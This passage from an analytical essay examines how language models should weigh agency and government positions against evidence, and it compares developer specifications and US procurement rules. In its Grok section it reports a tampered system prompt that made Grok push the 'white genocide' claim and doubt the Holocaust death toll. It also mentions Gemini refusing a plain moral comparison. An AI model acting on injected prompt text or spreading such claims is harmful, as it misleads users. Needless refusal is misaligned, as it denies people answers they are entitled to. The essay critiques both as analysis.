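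A model can also count the same endorsement twice. If its training text included an agency's position, its initial probability may already reflect that position. Suppose the agency's endorsement raised the probability from 0.30 to 0.66 during training. If a prompt then mentions the same endorsement and the model multiplies the odds by 4.5 again, it reaches 0.90, although it has learned nothing new. For a well-known official position, the warranted response to a source cue may therefore be no change. Positions published after training, or about invented subjects, are better for measuring excess deference.

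An error has different consequences when many people rely on the same model. If a million people each ask a different adviser about a claim, and each adviser has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, about 50,000 people get a wrong answer and the majority is almost certainly right. If they all ask one model with the same 5% chance of error, the expected number of wrong answers is still 50,000, but there is a 5% chance that all million people are wrong together, with no majority left to correct them. This is the extreme case, because a real model's answers vary with the wording of the question.

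People consult models on such questions. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyzed 250,000 conversations from one week and found that about 5.75% of US conversations on Claude.ai concerned politics, public policy or social issues. Only about 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for. More asked for information, such as where candidates stand, and the choice of sources matters most for these questions.

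It's unclear whether a model should defer more or less because so many people use it. If it follows official positions, journalists and specialists can at least see and challenge its errors, whereas a model that follows its own theory could spread a mistake that nobody else is looking for. But if millions of people get the official position from a model, their agreement is no longer independent evidence that the position is right.

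A model that defers to agencies also passes on any pressure that governments put on them. If models had simply followed the CDC's website, the officials who rewrote one page in November 2025 would have changed every such model's answers. Ignoring agencies wouldn't remove the problem, because states can also influence training text. A more robust policy is to report what the agency says, give the date, and state separately how strong the evidence is, so that readers can see when the agency's claim doesn't match the evidence. Loi recommends a similar practice called provenance, which means showing whether a claim comes from training, inference or a retrieved document.

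### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and values the company wants its models to have, says that to be calibrated, Claude's confidence should follow the evidence and sound reasoning, even when they conflict with the position of an official scientific or government body. This is close to Lackey's view. An agency's statement can count as evidence, but it doesn't replace the other evidence.

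In a passage quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, Anthropic also argues for high standards because people need to be able to trust what AIs tell them as AIs become more capable and influential. The rule depends on the model's ability to weigh evidence, because permission to disagree with official bodies could make a model with poor judgment less accurate.

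OpenAI released the current version of its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, on October 29, 2026, with *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the model should approach questions objectively by default and be truthful about its uncertainty. Users can ask it to take a particular perspective, but it shouldn't infer that they want one from what it thinks they would like to hear. This rule addresses sycophancy but doesn't specify how much weight the model should give an agency's statements.

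The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* was more specific. On factual questions, the model was to use evidence from "reliable sources" and emphasize the positions with the strongest scientific support. Where views differed, it was to give each one attention in proportion to both its acceptance and its evidence. Those two standards usually agree, but an official position can be widely accepted and poorly supported. The text didn't rank the standards or define a reliable source.

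Some of its examples did rely on institutions. In one approved answer, the model cites the findings of major medical bodies to support a paragraph against conversion therapy. Another example requires the model to give identical proofs of the Pythagorean theorem the same score whether the student is called Mike or Maria. The two examples fit Loi's distinction, since anyone can inspect a proof, but most readers must partly trust the research on a therapy.

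In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), Mowshowitz finds the new version philosophically and practically similar to the old one, and says it still consists of principles and rules of action, whereas Anthropic's constitution emphasizes character. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't show what to do in hard cases. The same complaint applies to examples of deference, since one in which a health agency and the specialists disagree would show readers much more than one in which everyone agrees.

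xAI took the most openly skeptical line. The instructions for Grok's replies on X that it published in May 2025 called the model "extremely skeptical" and told it not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". Few philosophers would defend *blind* deference, so everything depends on how a model interprets the instruction. It could check official claims more carefully, or it could simply lower its confidence in all of them. As the earlier scoring example showed, doubt improves accuracy only when it falls on the claims that are wrong.

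#### Grok in May 2025

On May 14, 2025, Grok began answering unrelated questions on X with remarks about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa. It told some users that its creators had instructed it to accept the claim as real. The South African government rejects the claim, but President Trump had endorsed it that week, so even a model that always deferred to governments would have had to choose which one to follow.

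xAI said that someone had changed the bot's prompt without authorization early that morning, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company said the change violated its policies. It promised more review and round-the-clock monitoring, and published Grok's prompts, which is how the line about mainstream authority became public.

At about the same time, Grok told a user that mainstream sources claim six million Jews were murdered in the Holocaust, but that it was skeptical of the figure because "numbers can be manipulated for political narratives". Grok later attributed this reply to a programming error and the same unauthorized change. The figure rests on two largely independent sources, Nazi records and population data from before and after the war, so strong doubt about it was plainly unwarranted.

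The cause of the Holocaust reply was not established. The unauthorized change, the standing skeptical instruction and the wording of the user's question are all possible causes. The reply looks like what a crude reading of the skeptical instruction would produce. xAI's explanation for the South Africa replies is plausible, since an inserted instruction would explain why Grok suddenly kept returning to one topic, but the company didn't publish the text of the change. Grok's own account of the Holocaust reply is weak evidence, because a model can't inspect the history of its prompt and may just be repeating news coverage.

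A researcher could easily have tested the instruction by running the same model with and without that line, on official claims that are well supported and others that proved wrong, and comparing the probabilities it assigned to them. If confidence fell equally on both kinds of claim, the instruction would have made the model more contrarian but no better at judging which claims to trust. No published test of this kind appears to exist for the May replies. In July 2025, after Grok praised Hitler, xAI said it had run experiments to find the responsible lines in the prompt. It named several, which concerned bluntness and matching the tone of a post, not deference to authority.

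### Federal rules on truth-seeking and neutrality

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that sets two principles for language models bought by federal agencies. "Truth-seeking" models must put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideologically neutral" models must not favor dogmas, and the order counts diversity, equity and inclusion among them. The order doesn't cover the chatbots that the public uses, but a developer may prefer to build one model for both agencies and the public.

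Neither principle makes an official position the standard of truth. Read literally, the first would require a model to describe the evidence on vaccines and autism accurately even if the CDC's website did not. But the agency that buys the model also judges whether it complies, and under the order, a vendor whose contract ends for noncompliance should pay for removing the model. A vendor that sold to the health department would therefore have a financial reason not to contradict it. In guidance issued in December 2025, the White House budget office mainly asks vendors for documentation and a way for users to report problems. The guidance includes no test of whether a model follows the evidence when its customer disagrees.

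The two principles can also conflict. The essay *AI's Political Architecture* recommends neutrality when evidence is mixed or a question depends on values, and a plain answer when the evidence is overwhelming. Its example is Google's Gemini, which in February 2024 declined to say whether Hitler had harmed society more than Elon Musk's memes. The essay proposes that developers document when their models default to neutrality and when they state a conclusion, and that outside organizations check these descriptions without deciding what is true.

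In one study, a representative sample of Americans rated the slant of models' answers to contentious political questions. Respondents saw most of the major models as leaning left, Grok most of all. Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers as higher quality when they saw them as unslanted. Public perception is a sensible standard for questions that evidence can't settle, such as whether to keep the death penalty. But on a factual claim that one party widely rejects, the same method would mark an accurate answer as slanted, and a developer who trained the slant away would make the model less truthful. Evaluators therefore have to classify each question as one of fact or value before they measure neutrality, and the agency buying the model shouldn't make that classification when its own position is in dispute.
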